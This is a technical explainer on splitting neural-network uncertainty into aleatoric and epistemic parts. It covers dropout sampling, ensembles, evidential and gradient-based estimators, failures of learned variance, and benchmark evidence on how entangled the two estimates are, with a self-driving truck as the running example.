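Kendall and Gal switched off 20% of the units after each layer and took 50 samples per image. With fewer samples, the spread is hard to measure. If the outputs follow a bell curve, a variance computed from 5 samples is typically off by about 70%, and one from 50 samples by about 20%.

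Their network took 150 ms to process one image of 640 × 480 pixels. The learned variance added almost nothing to that, but drawing 50 dropout samples often made the network about 50 times slower, or 7.5 seconds per image. At 15 m/s, the truck covers a little over 2 m in 150 ms and more than 110 m in 7.5 seconds. A truck 60 m from the crossing would be through it before the first estimate arrived. Networks with dropout only in their last few layers avoid most of the extra time, because the earlier layers need to run only once.

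### Ensembles and their cost

The other common way to get several sets of weights is to train several networks from different random starting points. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed this as a non-Bayesian alternative. Each network predicts a distribution rather than a single answer, so an ensemble can estimate both kinds of uncertainty.

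Ensembles also capture some uncertainty that comes from training itself. One reviewer of Kendall and Gal's paper objected that it ignored the gap between the weights where training stops and the best possible weights, since training a large network almost never reaches the minimum. Each member of an ensemble stops at different weights, so part of this gap shows up as disagreement between the members' predictions.

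An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the training, memory and computation of one. *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025) describes snapshot ensembles, which avoid the extra training by varying the learning rate in cycles during a single run. A sub-ensemble shares the early layers among all members and duplicates only the last ones.

Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models*, timed several of these methods on Depth Anything V2, a large pretrained network that estimates distance from a single photograph. The times below are in milliseconds per image on a data-center graphics card, for versions with about 25 million and 335 million weights.

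| Estimator | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 12.9 | 57.1 |
| Learned variance | 12.9 | 57.1 |
| Sub-ensemble, ten output heads | 36.5 | 131.6 |
| Original image plus two flipped copies | 40.0 | 172.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten samples | 128.4 | 569.8 |

On a current graphics card, ten dropout samples from the small network take less time than one pass took in 2017, but the large network still needs 570 ms, during which the truck travels 8.5 m. The sub-ensemble needs much less computation, but its ten heads all work from the same features. If the shared layers have discarded what makes an image unusual, nothing in those features would make the heads disagree more than usual.

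### Estimates from a single pass

Several methods try to estimate epistemic uncertainty without repeated runs. An evidential network outputs a distance, a noise variance, and a number that acts as a count of supporting observations. In the regression version that Amini and colleagues introduced in 2020, the epistemic variance is the noise variance divided by this count, so a noise variance of 5 and a count of 2.5 give an epistemic variance of 2. *Trust It or Not* (2026) adds an evidential output to networks that reconstruct 3D scenes from photographs, to catch large errors that the networks make with high confidence. However, training covers only familiar inputs, and nothing in it forces the count to fall on unfamiliar ones. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) found an evidential network among the weakest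 of 17 estimators.

Another approach uses the network's internal features to measure how far an input lies from the training data. It fails if the network maps a strange input onto the features of a familiar one, a problem called feature collapse. A network trained on cars at 10 to 15 m/s might represent everything above 14 m/s in the same way, and a car at 23 m/s would then look ordinary. Spectral normalization guards against this by limiting how much each layer can stretch differences between inputs. In many networks a layer computes $x + g(x)$. If $g$ never stretches a distance by more than a factor $k < 1$, two inputs $d$ apart stay at least $(1-k)d$ apart after the layer. In tests by Wizgall and colleagues, spectral normalization improved the estimates that depend on one network's features and made no difference to ensembles or dropout.

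A third family of methods uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the weights changed slightly. If the weights have covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and the output has gradient $g$, the variance of the output is approximately $g^\top\Sigma g$. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) replaces $\Sigma$, which is very hard to compute, with the identity matrix. The estimate is then the squared length of the gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass to compute.

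The shortcut discards information about where the training data lie. For the straight line for stopping distance, $a + bv$, the gradient with respect to $a$ and $b$ is $(1, v)$, with squared length $1 + v^2$. This is 157 at 12.5 m/s, in the middle of the measurements, and 1 at a standstill, where there are no measurements. Grünefeld and colleagues developed the method for large language models and argue that the covariance of a large network is close to a multiple of the identity. On small test problems, their estimates had rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.99 with a reference calculation that takes much more computation, so the quality of the estimates depends heavily on the problem.

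### Adding the two variances

Suppose the software has run the network $T$ times, with dropout or with different ensemble members, and run $t$ has produced a distance $\hat y_t$ and a variance $\sigma_t^2$. Kendall and Gal combine them as

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sigma_t^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat y_t^2 - \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat y_t\right)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

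The total variance is the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted distances. This follows from the law of total variance for a mixture of $T$ equally likely models.

Here are two invented cars, each with five predictions in meters and square meters:

| | Distances | Variances | Average distance | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar car | 40, 42, 41, 39, 43 | 4, 5, 4, 6, 6 | 41 | 5 | 2 |
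| Unfamiliar car | 30, 52, 41, 25, 57 | 4, 5, 4, 6, 6 | 41 | 5 | 150.8 |

For the familiar car, the deviations from the average are −1, 1, 0, −2 and 2. Their squares add up to 10, which gives an average of 2. For the unfamiliar car, the deviations are −11, 11, 0, −16 and 16, and their squares add up to 754.

The average distance and the learned variance are the same for both cars, so a system that used only those would treat them alike. The familiar car's total variance is 7, which gives a typical error of about 2.6 m. If the car is doing 15 m/s, its arrival time of 2.7 seconds is uncertain by less than 0.2 seconds. For the unfamiliar car, the typical error is about 12.5 m, and its arrival time ranges from 1.7 to 3.8 seconds across the five predictions, which could easily include both a safe gap and a collision.

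Some implementations divide the sum of squares by $T-1$ instead of $T$, as Landgraf and colleagues do for dropout and sub-ensembles. With five predictions, that raises the epistemic variances in the table to 2.5 and 188.5. When there are only a few samples, a threshold tuned with one convention therefore won't suit the other.

### The split for categories

For categories, the usual split uses entropy. It applies the disagreement formula to the sampled networks, with $p_t$ for each separate forecast and $\bar p$ for their average:

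$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t) + \left[H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)\right].$$

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part. The term in brackets is the epistemic part, known as the mutual information between the forecast and the weights. Suppose five models each estimate the probability that a pale shape across the road is a trailer. With natural logarithms, in which a 50/50 forecast has an entropy of 0.693 instead of 1 bit, three possible outcomes are:

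| Five forecasts | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 100%, 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.673 | 0 | 0.673 |
| 90%, 80%, 50%, 20%, 10% | 0.693 | 0.469 | 0.224 |

When all five models predict a 50% chance of a trailer, the uncertainty is purely aleatoric. When three are certain there is a trailer and two are certain there isn't, the averaged forecast is 60%, with an entropy of 0.673, and all of that entropy is epistemic. Most real cases mix the two kinds of uncertainty, as in the bottom row.

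Variance works for categories too. A yes-or-no forecast with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, and the total splits into the average of $p_t(1-p_t)$ and the variance of the $p_t$. The three rows then give 0.25 and 0, 0 and 0.24, and 0.15 and 0.10. Grünefeld and colleagues prefer this version because it avoids formal defects that Wimmer and colleagues found in the entropy version. One defect is that the same gap between two models' probabilities gives different mutual information depending on where the probabilities lie. Two models at 40% and 60% have a mutual information of 0.020, while two at 0% and 20% have 0.075. The variance of the $p_t$ is 0.01 in both cases.

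Whether this is a defect depends on the decision. The difference between a 40% and a 60% chance of a trailer matters little, since the truck should brake in either case, but the difference between 0% and 20% matters a great deal. Like the entropy version, the variance version gives a higher epistemic score to the learner with two surviving models (0.25) than to one for whom every probability is equally plausible (0.083).

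### Accuracy in 2017

Kendall and Gal presented their method partly as a way to make networks more accurate. They tested it on CamVid, the small set of road scenes, using mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions as a percentage of the total area they cover, averaged over 11 classes. The plain network scored 67.1. Adding noise on the logits raised the score to 67.4, dropout sampling raised it to 67.2, and using both raised it to 67.5, a record at the time. The full gain of 0.4 points is small, only twice the 0.2 points by which their rebuild of the plain network beat the original version.

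The gain was larger on Make3D, a set of outdoor photographs with laser-scanned distances, where the average relative error fell from 0.167 to 0.149. The learned variance alone produced the full improvement, while dropout sampling alone reduced the error to 0.162. The root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, rose slightly from 3.92 to 3.93 with the learned variance and to 4.08 with both methods. This could be expected from a loss that discounts difficult pixels, because it improves the typical pixel but gives up some accuracy on the worst ones, which matter more to drivers.

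### What perception networks use now

Learned variance is now used much more widely than sampling. *VGGT* (2025) reconstructs a scene in 3D from many photographs in one pass, and its depth loss is a version of the aleatoric loss. *DriveVGGT* (2025) and *DVGT* (2025) adapt the design to a car's several cameras and keep this kind of loss. VGGT's successor, *VGGT-Ω* (2026), also keeps it.

Apart from a term that compares neighboring pixels, their loss for a pixel with error $e$ is $w|e| - \alpha\log w$, where the network predicts the weight $w$ and the designer fixes $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $w$ is the inverse of the expected error, this is the Laplace version of Kendall and Gal's loss. The loss is smallest at $w = \alpha/|e|$. *DVGT* sets $\alpha$ to 2, so the best weight for an error of 3 m is 0.67, whose inverse is 1.5 m. The inverse must therefore be multiplied by $\alpha$ to give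 the error in meters. The papers also call $w$ an uncertainty, although it is larger where the network is more certain.

Hillemann, Langendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT*, tested these outputs on 15 scenes of small objects measured with a precise scanner, from a dataset VGGT had not been trained on. They counted a point as inaccurate if it was more than 1 mm off, and as uncertain if it was in the less certain half. Among inaccurate points, 61.2% were uncertain when the network predicted 3D points directly, and 53.9% when they computed the points from the depth maps and estimated camera positions, compared with 50% expected by chance.

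Hillemann and colleagues suspect that the depth route is overconfident because the network attaches no uncertainty to the camera positions, and *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) describes the same gap in related models. In one scene, the network was very uncertain about the windows of a model building, which are not real glass, yet its accuracy there was only slightly below average. Hillemann and colleagues think it had learned that windows are usually hard. A learned variance works this way, so it reflects the training data even when the scene is different.

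These reconstruction networks do not estimate epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic estimators are still common in research, and the 17 methods that Wizgall and colleagues compared include ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, evidential networks, distance-based methods and Laplace approximations, which estimate the posterior from the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. No single method has replaced the others. The reconstruction networks omit epistemic uncertainty partly because estimating it takes more computation, whereas a learned variance, which captures aleatoric uncertainty, adds almost none.

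### Hard examples that pass for noise

Learning the variance can cause training problems that affect both outputs. Dividing the error by the variance is meant to reduce the influence of bad labels, but it also reduces the influence of examples the network hasn't learned yet. If the predicted variance matches the squared error, the strength of an example's pull on the prediction is one divided by its error, so an example that is 0.1 m off has a strength of 10 and one that is 5 m off has a strength of 0.2. With ordinary squared error, the strengths would be 0.1 and 5.

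Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, demonstrated the effect on a simple sine curve with very little noise. A network trained with squared error fitted the curve after 100,000 updates, but one trained with the learned-variance loss still missed part of it after 10 million. After it fitted one stretch early, the rest of the curve counted less and less in training. In another test, a network had to predict how an object would move after an action, and it assigned high uncertainty to some examples instead of learning to predict them. These were the most important examples, in which something physically non-trivial happened.

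The same could happen with the car at 23 m/s. Even if the training set includes a few speeding cars, they are rare and hard to fit at first, so the network may assign them a large variance and stop learning from them. A truck that relied on this variance would then treat a gap in the training as random noise.

Seitzer and colleagues propose multiplying each example's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treating this factor as a constant when updating the weights. With $\beta = 0$ the loss is unchanged, and with $\beta = 1$ the distance estimate trains exactly as it would under squared error. They recommend 0.5. On a dataset of indoor depth images, this lowered the root-mean-square error from 0.385 to 0.379, close to the 0.378 achieved with squared error. But the log-likelihood, which measures the quality of the variances as well as the distances, worsened from −4.52 to −7.50.

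### Variances that shrink to zero

The opposite failure occurs when a network is large enough to memorize its training data. If the error on an example is zero, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}s$, which falls without limit as the predicted variance approaches zero. If the error on a training image is 1 cm, the loss is lowest, at −4.1, when the predicted variance is 0.0001 m². If the network then predicts the same variance for a new image and is 3 m off, the loss is about 45,000.

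Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, prove that the loss has no finite minimum unless training penalizes complexity in both the network's estimates and its variances. As they varied the two penalties, they saw a sharp transition between networks that fit all the variation in the data and estimate no noise, and networks that predict a constant and attribute all variation to noise. Useful settings lie in a fairly narrow region in between.

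Using completely separate networks for the estimate and its variance, which a reviewer of Kendall and Gal had asked about, wouldn't prevent the failures, because they also occurred when Wong-Toi and colleagues used separate networks. Sharing a network can cause another problem, because a network that learns only to estimate distance may discard anything that doesn't change the estimate. Glare, for example, may leave the average distance unchanged but make every estimate less reliable, and a variance output that relies on the network's features could miss it.

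Jordahn and colleagues found that the older training methods work well, provided that training continues until the estimates themselves stop improving and the variances are then rescaled on data the network has not seen. Without the rescaling, the variances were close to zero, although they often still ranked the examples correctly. These results partly contradict Seitzer and colleagues, because the problem they described generally did not appear. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that researchers often stop training too early because they watch the combined score instead of the accuracy of the estimates.

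They also propose a simpler procedure. The engineer trains an ordinary network without a variance output, freezes it, and fits small variance outputs to its intermediate layers on held-out data. This does not change the accuracy of the estimates, and it counters both the shrinking variances and the neglect of hard examples. In predicting a property of molecules, 200 held-out examples were enough to beat networks that had learned both outputs together. Their other tests covered the ages of faces, house prices and the release years of songs, and none used driving data. The scale of distances may also matter in driving. When Landgraf and colleagues trained on aerial photographs, where distances were much larger than in their other datasets, the learned variance of the small network flagged only 24% of the inaccurate pixels, against 67% for Monte Carlo dropout. They attribute this to the large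 distances, which inflate the loss, and they had not adjusted the training settings to compensate.

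## Testing whether the two estimates measure different things

The formulas for splitting uncertainty always output two numbers, even if both measure the same thing. If the truck should slow down when one number is high and fall back on a fixed stop when the other is high, the two must respond to different causes. The simplest test is to change the data and see which number changes.

### More data and foreign data

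More training data should lower the epistemic estimate without changing the aleatoric one, and images unlike the training set should raise only the epistemic estimate. To check this, Kendall and Gal trained their depth network on a quarter, a half and all of Make3D's 400 training photographs, and their labelling network on the same fractions of CamVid's 367 road scenes. They then tested the networks on ordinary test images and on indoor photographs from NYUv2, which are unlike either training set.

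| Training set | Test images | Depth, aleatoric | Depth, epistemic | Labels, aleatoric | Labels, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | Same kind | 0.506 | 7.73 | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Half | Same kind | 0.521 | 4.38 | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| All | Same kind | 0.485 | 2.78 | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Quarter | Indoor | 0.388 | 15.0 | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| All | Indoor | 0.461 | 4.87 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

The depth figures are variances. For labels, the aleatoric figure is an entropy and the epistemic figure is the variance of the logits, in thousandths, so figures can be compared only within a column.

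On familiar images, the depth network's epistemic variance fell by 64% when the training set quadrupled, while its aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5, as expected. (A simple model in which the variance due to limited data is inversely proportional to the number of examples predicts a fall of 75%.) On indoor images, only the epistemic variance rose.

Two results in the depth columns are less reassuring. The fully trained network had an epistemic variance of 4.87 on foreign images, which is lower than the 7.73 of the quarter-trained network on familiar ones. A threshold of 6 applied to both networks would flag the familiar images and miss the foreign ones. Also, the epistemic variance on indoor images fell by two-thirds as Kendall and Gal added more outdoor training images. They conclude that more data can't explain away epistemic uncertainty on foreign images, and the labelling figures (10.9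 and 11.8) support this, but the depth figures do not. The network may have learned something about depth that also holds indoors, or it may just have become more confident. The table doesn't report errors on the indoor images, so we can't tell which.

The sizes of the variances are also doubtful. The fully trained depth network had a root-mean-square error of 3.87 m, or about 15 m² when squared, but its two variances add up to only 3.3. Kendall and Gal give no units for the variances. If they are in square meters, the network's typical error was about twice as large as it predicted.

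The labelling network's results fit the theory less well. Kendall and Gal write that aleatoric uncertainty "does not increase for out-of-data examples", yet the aleatoric entropy rose from 0.111 on road scenes to 0.264 on indoor ones. The epistemic figure rose almost ninefold, so it is still the better sign of an unfamiliar image. But software that took a high aleatoric entropy to mean "ambiguous, but well understood" would misread the indoor pictures, because the network's 11 classes, such as "road" and "building", include no correct label for objects like sofas.

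Kirchhof and colleagues attribute the rise to classifiers' tendency to output flatter class probabilities on unfamiliar images. Flatter probabilities have higher entropy, and the aleatoric formula averages those entropies. The paper also cites experiments by Valdenegro-Toro and Mori in which regression models output nearly constant variances on unfamiliar data. In both cases the network is extrapolating, so its noise estimate is as unfounded as its prediction.

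In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues list this table, and the sentence about out-of-data examples, among the misleading parts of the 2017 paper. They argue that the aleatoric formula averages over currently plausible models, so it only estimates the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data. That estimate can be far off when data are scarce.

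Suppose half the cars at a junction turn, so the true aleatoric entropy is 0.693 in natural logarithms. A learner applies Bayes' rule exactly, starting with every turning rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The formula gives an aleatoric entropy of 0.50 before the learner has observed any cars, 0.65 after ten cars of which five turned, and 0.69 after 100 evenly split cars. The estimate of supposedly irreducible uncertainty therefore grows by more than a third as data come in. A correct method need not produce a flat aleatoric estimate, so the steady values on Make3D may only mean that 100 photographs, each with thousands of pixels, were enough to determine the noise level.

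Kendall and Gal also discarded the most uncertain pixels in stages and measured the accuracy of the rest. Accuracy improved each time, and the curve for a network with only a learned variance was very similar to the curve for one with only dropout sampling. They suggest that a network that models only one kind of uncertainty partly compensates for the missing kind. Either estimate can therefore help find pixels that are likely to be wrong, but it may not show why they are wrong.

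### How closely the two estimates move together

The next test needs no retraining. An engineer computes both estimates for every test image, sorts the images by each, and compares the two orders using rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, ran this test on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) and CIFAR-10 (tiny images in ten). They rebuilt 19 uncertainty methods on the same network designs, tuned each one, and repeated the best setting with five random seeds. Twelve of the methods output a whole distribution over forecasts, which the entropy formula needs. The rank correlation between these methods' aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet, and was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10. Kirchhof and colleagues, in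 their review, give the range as 0.8 to 0.999. A different decomposition formula gave similar results.

If the images are split at the median of each estimate and the estimates are unrelated, half of the images will be high on one and low on the other. If the estimates instead follow a joint bell curve, about 21% of images fall in these mixed groups at a rank correlation of 0.78, and about 4% at 0.99. The mixed groups are the ones that matter for the truck, because they are where caution and distrust call for different actions. At a correlation of 0.99, an alarm based on one estimate adds almost nothing to an alarm based on the other.

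Some of the correlation is real. ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so a network should know less about the ambiguous ones. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated how much correlation this causes by comparing the epistemic estimates with the disagreement among people who labelled the same images, and found at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of an ordinary network and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images, allowing for how much the features normally vary. So the two estimates can be nearly unrelated on these data, and most of the correlation of 0.78 and above comes from the formulas. Bickford Smith and colleagues interpret the correlation as a sign that both formulas are inaccurate when data are limited, which fits the turning-car calculation.

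Mucsányi and colleagues also tested each estimate on its intended task. To test the epistemic estimates, they mixed ordinary photographs with corrupted versions and measured how often a corrupted image got a higher uncertainty than a clean one, where guessing would give 50%. The Mahalanobis distance did best, though they attribute this to having tuned it on the same corruptions at the same strength, and it lost its lead when they made the corruption one step stronger. The weakest method, which also measures distance to the training images, scored 67.5%. To test the aleatoric estimates, they compared them with human disagreement, and almost all methods had rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.46.

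The formulas' epistemic term was often not the best score for finding corrupted images. For an ensemble that shares most of its layers, using that term instead of the best available score made it perform only about as well as a plain network. Kirchhof and colleagues add that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates were about as good as each other at spotting foreign images and at predicting human disagreement.

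Total uncertainty performed much better than the separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates. Most methods, including a plain network, detected their own errors about equally well, and on ImageNet they still did so reliably when corruption had pushed accuracy below 25%. On CIFAR-10, error detection got worse as accuracy fell. The methods also ranked substantially differently on the two datasets in nine of thirteen tasks. A team that picks an estimator using a small public dataset therefore learns little about how it will perform on road images.

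### Comparing the estimates with a known truth

A correlation between two estimates can't show which of them is wrong, or whether both are. Checking that requires the true uncertainty, which is unknown for real data, so Wizgall and colleagues built data for which it is known. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets, such as the chemical measurements of wines, and replaced the outcomes with values generated from a random function plus noise. They used three families of functions, four patterns of noise and two ways of covering the inputs with training data, which gave 312 tasks. Because they knew which functions were possible and how likely each was, they could work out which functions were still plausible given the training data and how much those functions differed.

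Their main measure of epistemic uncertainty includes a term that ensembles miss. With squared error, the expected loss of a prediction $\hat y$ is

$$\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(f) + (\bar f - \hat y)^2}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $f$ is the value of the unknown function at this input, and $\bar f$ is the average of $f$ over the functions that still fit the data. The last term is the gap between the best prediction that the data allow and the one the network makes.

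Suppose the functions that remain plausible given the data give a mean arrival time of 6 seconds for a car, with a variance of 1, and the network predicts 4 seconds. The epistemic uncertainty is then 1 + (6 − 4)² = 5. If every member of an ensemble predicts about 4 seconds, their disagreement is close to zero, even though the prediction is badly off and the data would have supported a better one.

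Wizgall and colleagues compared the estimates of 17 methods with the true values, again by rank correlation. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for the epistemic estimates and from 0.42 to 0.86 for the aleatoric ones. The two best methods use Gaussian processes, a kind of model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. For every method, the epistemic estimate followed the variance term more closely than it followed the full epistemic uncertainty, so the estimates mostly missed the gap term. The ranking of the methods was fairly stable across datasets, noise patterns and function families.

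They could also compute how strongly the true values correlate, and found a rank correlation of 0.42 between the true aleatoric uncertainty and the variance term. The correlation isn't zero because noisy cases are harder to learn. If a network has to learn an average from $n$ noisy examples, the variance of its estimate is about $\sigma^2/n$. With 100 examples of each kind of car, that variance is 1 for a kind whose distance readings have a noise variance of 100, and 0.04 for a kind with a noise variance of 4. A method whose two estimates were uncorrelated would therefore be wrong too.

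| Method | Correlation of its two estimates | Excess over the truth, variance term only | Excess over the truth, variance and gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |

Under the narrower definition, in which epistemic uncertainty means the variance term, an ensemble's estimates are slightly less entangled than they should be. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that, at least under this definition, the problem is less severe than Mucsányi and colleagues had reported. Wizgall and colleagues predicted numbers, for which a network has a separate variance output, while Mucsányi and colleagues classified images, where both estimates come from the same class probabilities. This difference probably matters here. A driving system does both kinds of task, so it may have usable separate estimates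 for a car's distance and nearly useless ones for its type. However, the 2026 tests used only tabular data and small networks, so the correlations may not carry over to camera images.

Low entanglement was also a poor guide to quality, because the methods with the least excess correlation did not match the truth best.

### Why spotting foreign data is a poor substitute

The true uncertainty is usually unknown, so most researchers judge epistemic estimates by whether they rise on data unlike the training data. Wizgall and colleagues tested this shortcut by training all the methods on white wines and checking whether the epistemic estimate was higher for red wines than for unseen white wines.

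The shortcut worked on the full set of wines. Red and white wines have very different measurements, so a simple distance calculation told them apart 98% of the time. The methods that did well were mostly the ones that had matched the known truth.

Then they selected red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The red wines still had unusual combinations of measurements, and a classifier trained on both colors could separate them 95% of the time. But the two rankings of methods no longer agreed. Ensembles now did best, at 67%, while the two methods that had tracked the truth most closely were near 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

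A car at the crossing can differ from the training data in two ways. It can be driving far faster than any car in training, which makes it unusual on a single measurement. It can also have its turn signal on while speeding up, in which case its speed, position and signal are each ordinary and only the combination is rare. An estimator that passes a test with the fast car may miss the second one.

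### What a small ensemble cannot output

When models predict categories, part of the problem is mathematical, because a limited number of models can produce only some pairs of aleatoric and epistemic values. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) works out which pairs are possible.

When five models each forecast the probability that a car will turn, the aleatoric estimate is zero only if every model gives a probability of 0 or 1. The models can then split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the epistemic estimate must be 0, 0.500 or 0.673. For any other value, at least one model must give a probability between 0 and 1, which raises the aleatoric estimate above zero.

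Christensen and colleagues show that the cheapest way to do this is for one model to hedge between two outcomes while the rest stay certain. They prove it for two classes. For more classes it is a conjecture that their simulations support. If the hedging model gives one outcome a probability $s$, the aleatoric estimate for $N$ models is

$$\frac{1}{N}\big[-s\log s-(1-s)\log(1-s)\big]\le\frac{\log 2}{N}.$$

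The forbidden pairs therefore all have an aleatoric entropy below $\log(2)/N$, which is 0.139 for five models. Below that value, the two estimates cannot vary independently.

Suppose four models are certain that the car will go straight and the fifth gives that a probability of 90%. The averaged forecast is 98%, with an entropy of 0.098. The aleatoric estimate is 0.065 and the epistemic estimate is 0.033. So the formula puts two-thirds of the uncertainty down to chance, although all that has happened is that one model out of five disagrees a little with the others. The same thing happens, more strongly, as the fifth model becomes surer:

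| Fifth model's probability that the car turns | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.135 | 0.144 | 52% |
| 10% | 0.065 | 0.033 | 34% |
| 1% | 0.011 | 0.003 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 0.0016 | 0.0003 | 17% |

Each row gives the largest epistemic share that five models can produce at that level of total uncertainty. When the total is below about 0.26, the aleatoric estimate must exceed the epistemic one, whatever the cause of the uncertainty, so a rule such as "distrust the model if the epistemic part exceeds the aleatoric part" would never apply to a confident ensemble.

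Using more models helps. With 20 models, 19 certain and one at 90%, the epistemic share is 48%, compared with 34% for the original five. Switching from entropy to variance doesn't obviously help. The proof covers only the entropy version, but for the original five forecasts the variance version gives an aleatoric part of 0.018 and an epistemic part of 0.0016, so the epistemic share is only 8%.

### Epistemic estimates shrink as networks grow

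Larger networks tend to be more confident, which moves their forecasts down the table. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with 4 million to 41 million weights and held back three classes from each dataset to use as unfamiliar images. As the networks grew, both estimates fell, and the epistemic share of the total fell to about 20% for the largest. Researchers call this epistemic collapse. The amount of training data stayed the same, so the smaller epistemic estimates did not mean that the larger networks had trained on more.

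Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on possible pairs is only part of the explanation. They also report Andreas Kirsch's proposal that a large network behaves like an ensemble internally, with its parts averaging out their differences, so that several such networks disagree less with one another. The two accounts are compatible, since Kirsch's offers a reason for the agreement and the arithmetic describes how that agreement affects the formula's result.

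Small ensembles also underestimate disagreement on average, much as a variance computed from a few samples is too low on average. After Christensen and colleagues applied a statistical correction, the average epistemic estimate hardly changed with the number of models, at least when there were as many models as classes or more.

Despite the collapse in their epistemic estimates, the larger networks were better at telling held-back classes from familiar ones. But an alarm threshold set on a small network will trigger less often on a larger one, including on inputs that are at least as unfamiliar to the larger network. In many of these runs, the aleatoric estimate was better than the epistemic one at spotting foreign images, which is the reverse of what their names suggest.

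### Training the two estimates on separate signals

Both estimates usually come from the same forecasts, so some entanglement is hard to avoid. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a text classifier two extra outputs, each with its own weights and training target. One learns to predict how far the network's answers are from the labels, and the other how much human annotators disagree, measured by the entropy of their labels. If three out of five people call a remark about a restaurant's food positive and two can't tell, the second target is 0.67. The separation is "structural" because no training signal passes between the two sets of weights.

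On five text benchmarks, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.75 to 0.84 with standard methods and 0.05 to 0.08 with the separated outputs. Part of that drop comes from an extra term in the loss that penalizes correlation. The correlation was 0.12 to 0.23 in 24 runs on the restaurant reviews without that term.

A penalty can make two outputs uncorrelated without making either right, so the comparisons with outside evidence matter more. On two sets of questions, some with several defensible answers, the aleatoric output had correlations of 0.45 and 0.42 with an independent measure of ambiguity, against 0.31 and 0.27 for the best competitor. The epistemic output had correlations of 0.33 to 0.38 with actual errors, a small improvement on the other methods' 0.22 to 0.33.

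Mukherjee and colleagues sorted 500 questions into four groups by whether each estimate was high or low. With a standard method, 79% of the questions were high on both estimates or low on both. With the separated outputs, each group had between 118 and 136 questions, so about half of the questions were high on only one estimate. The network was right on 83% of the questions where only aleatoric uncertainty was high and on 66% of those where only epistemic uncertainty was high, so the groups differed in the way the names imply.

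The approach depends on labels of ambiguity. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, tested the effect of removing them in a related system, CREDENCE, which estimates epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement of five small prediction heads. On restaurant reviews, the aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.785 with annotators' disagreement when the system trained on that disagreement, 0.523 when it used a learned variance without such labels, and 0.356 when it had no dedicated output for aleatoric uncertainty. The epistemic estimate had a correlation of only about 0.28 with errors in every version.

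A driving team could get such labels for pixels by paying several people to label the same image. They are harder to get for decisions, because each recorded approach to a junction has only one outcome. A simulator can replay the same moment hundreds of times with different random traffic, and the spread of the results directly measures the aleatoric part. The usefulness of this measure depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

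A network's prediction of its own error is a flawed estimate of epistemic uncertainty because it includes error from randomness as well as from lack of knowledge. If a car has a true 50% chance of turning, even a perfect forecast of 50% is off by 0.5 whichever way the car goes. Like the count in an evidential network, the predicted error also need not rise on unfamiliar inputs. In tests by Wizgall and colleagues, a method that learns to predict its own error was among the two worst at matching the true epistemic uncertainty.

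### What the results mean for a driving system

The truck's software should first check whether the input is familiar, and treat the aleatoric estimate as real odds only if it is. On images unlike the training data, the aleatoric estimate rose in one of Kendall and Gal's tests and fell in the other, and in neither case was it supported by data. Kirchhof and colleagues describe recent methods that measure how far the input is from the training data, then compute the classifier's own uncertainty, and can reject the prediction based on either result. The second check is more likely to add information if the two estimates come from different calculations, as they did in the pair with a correlation of 0.15.

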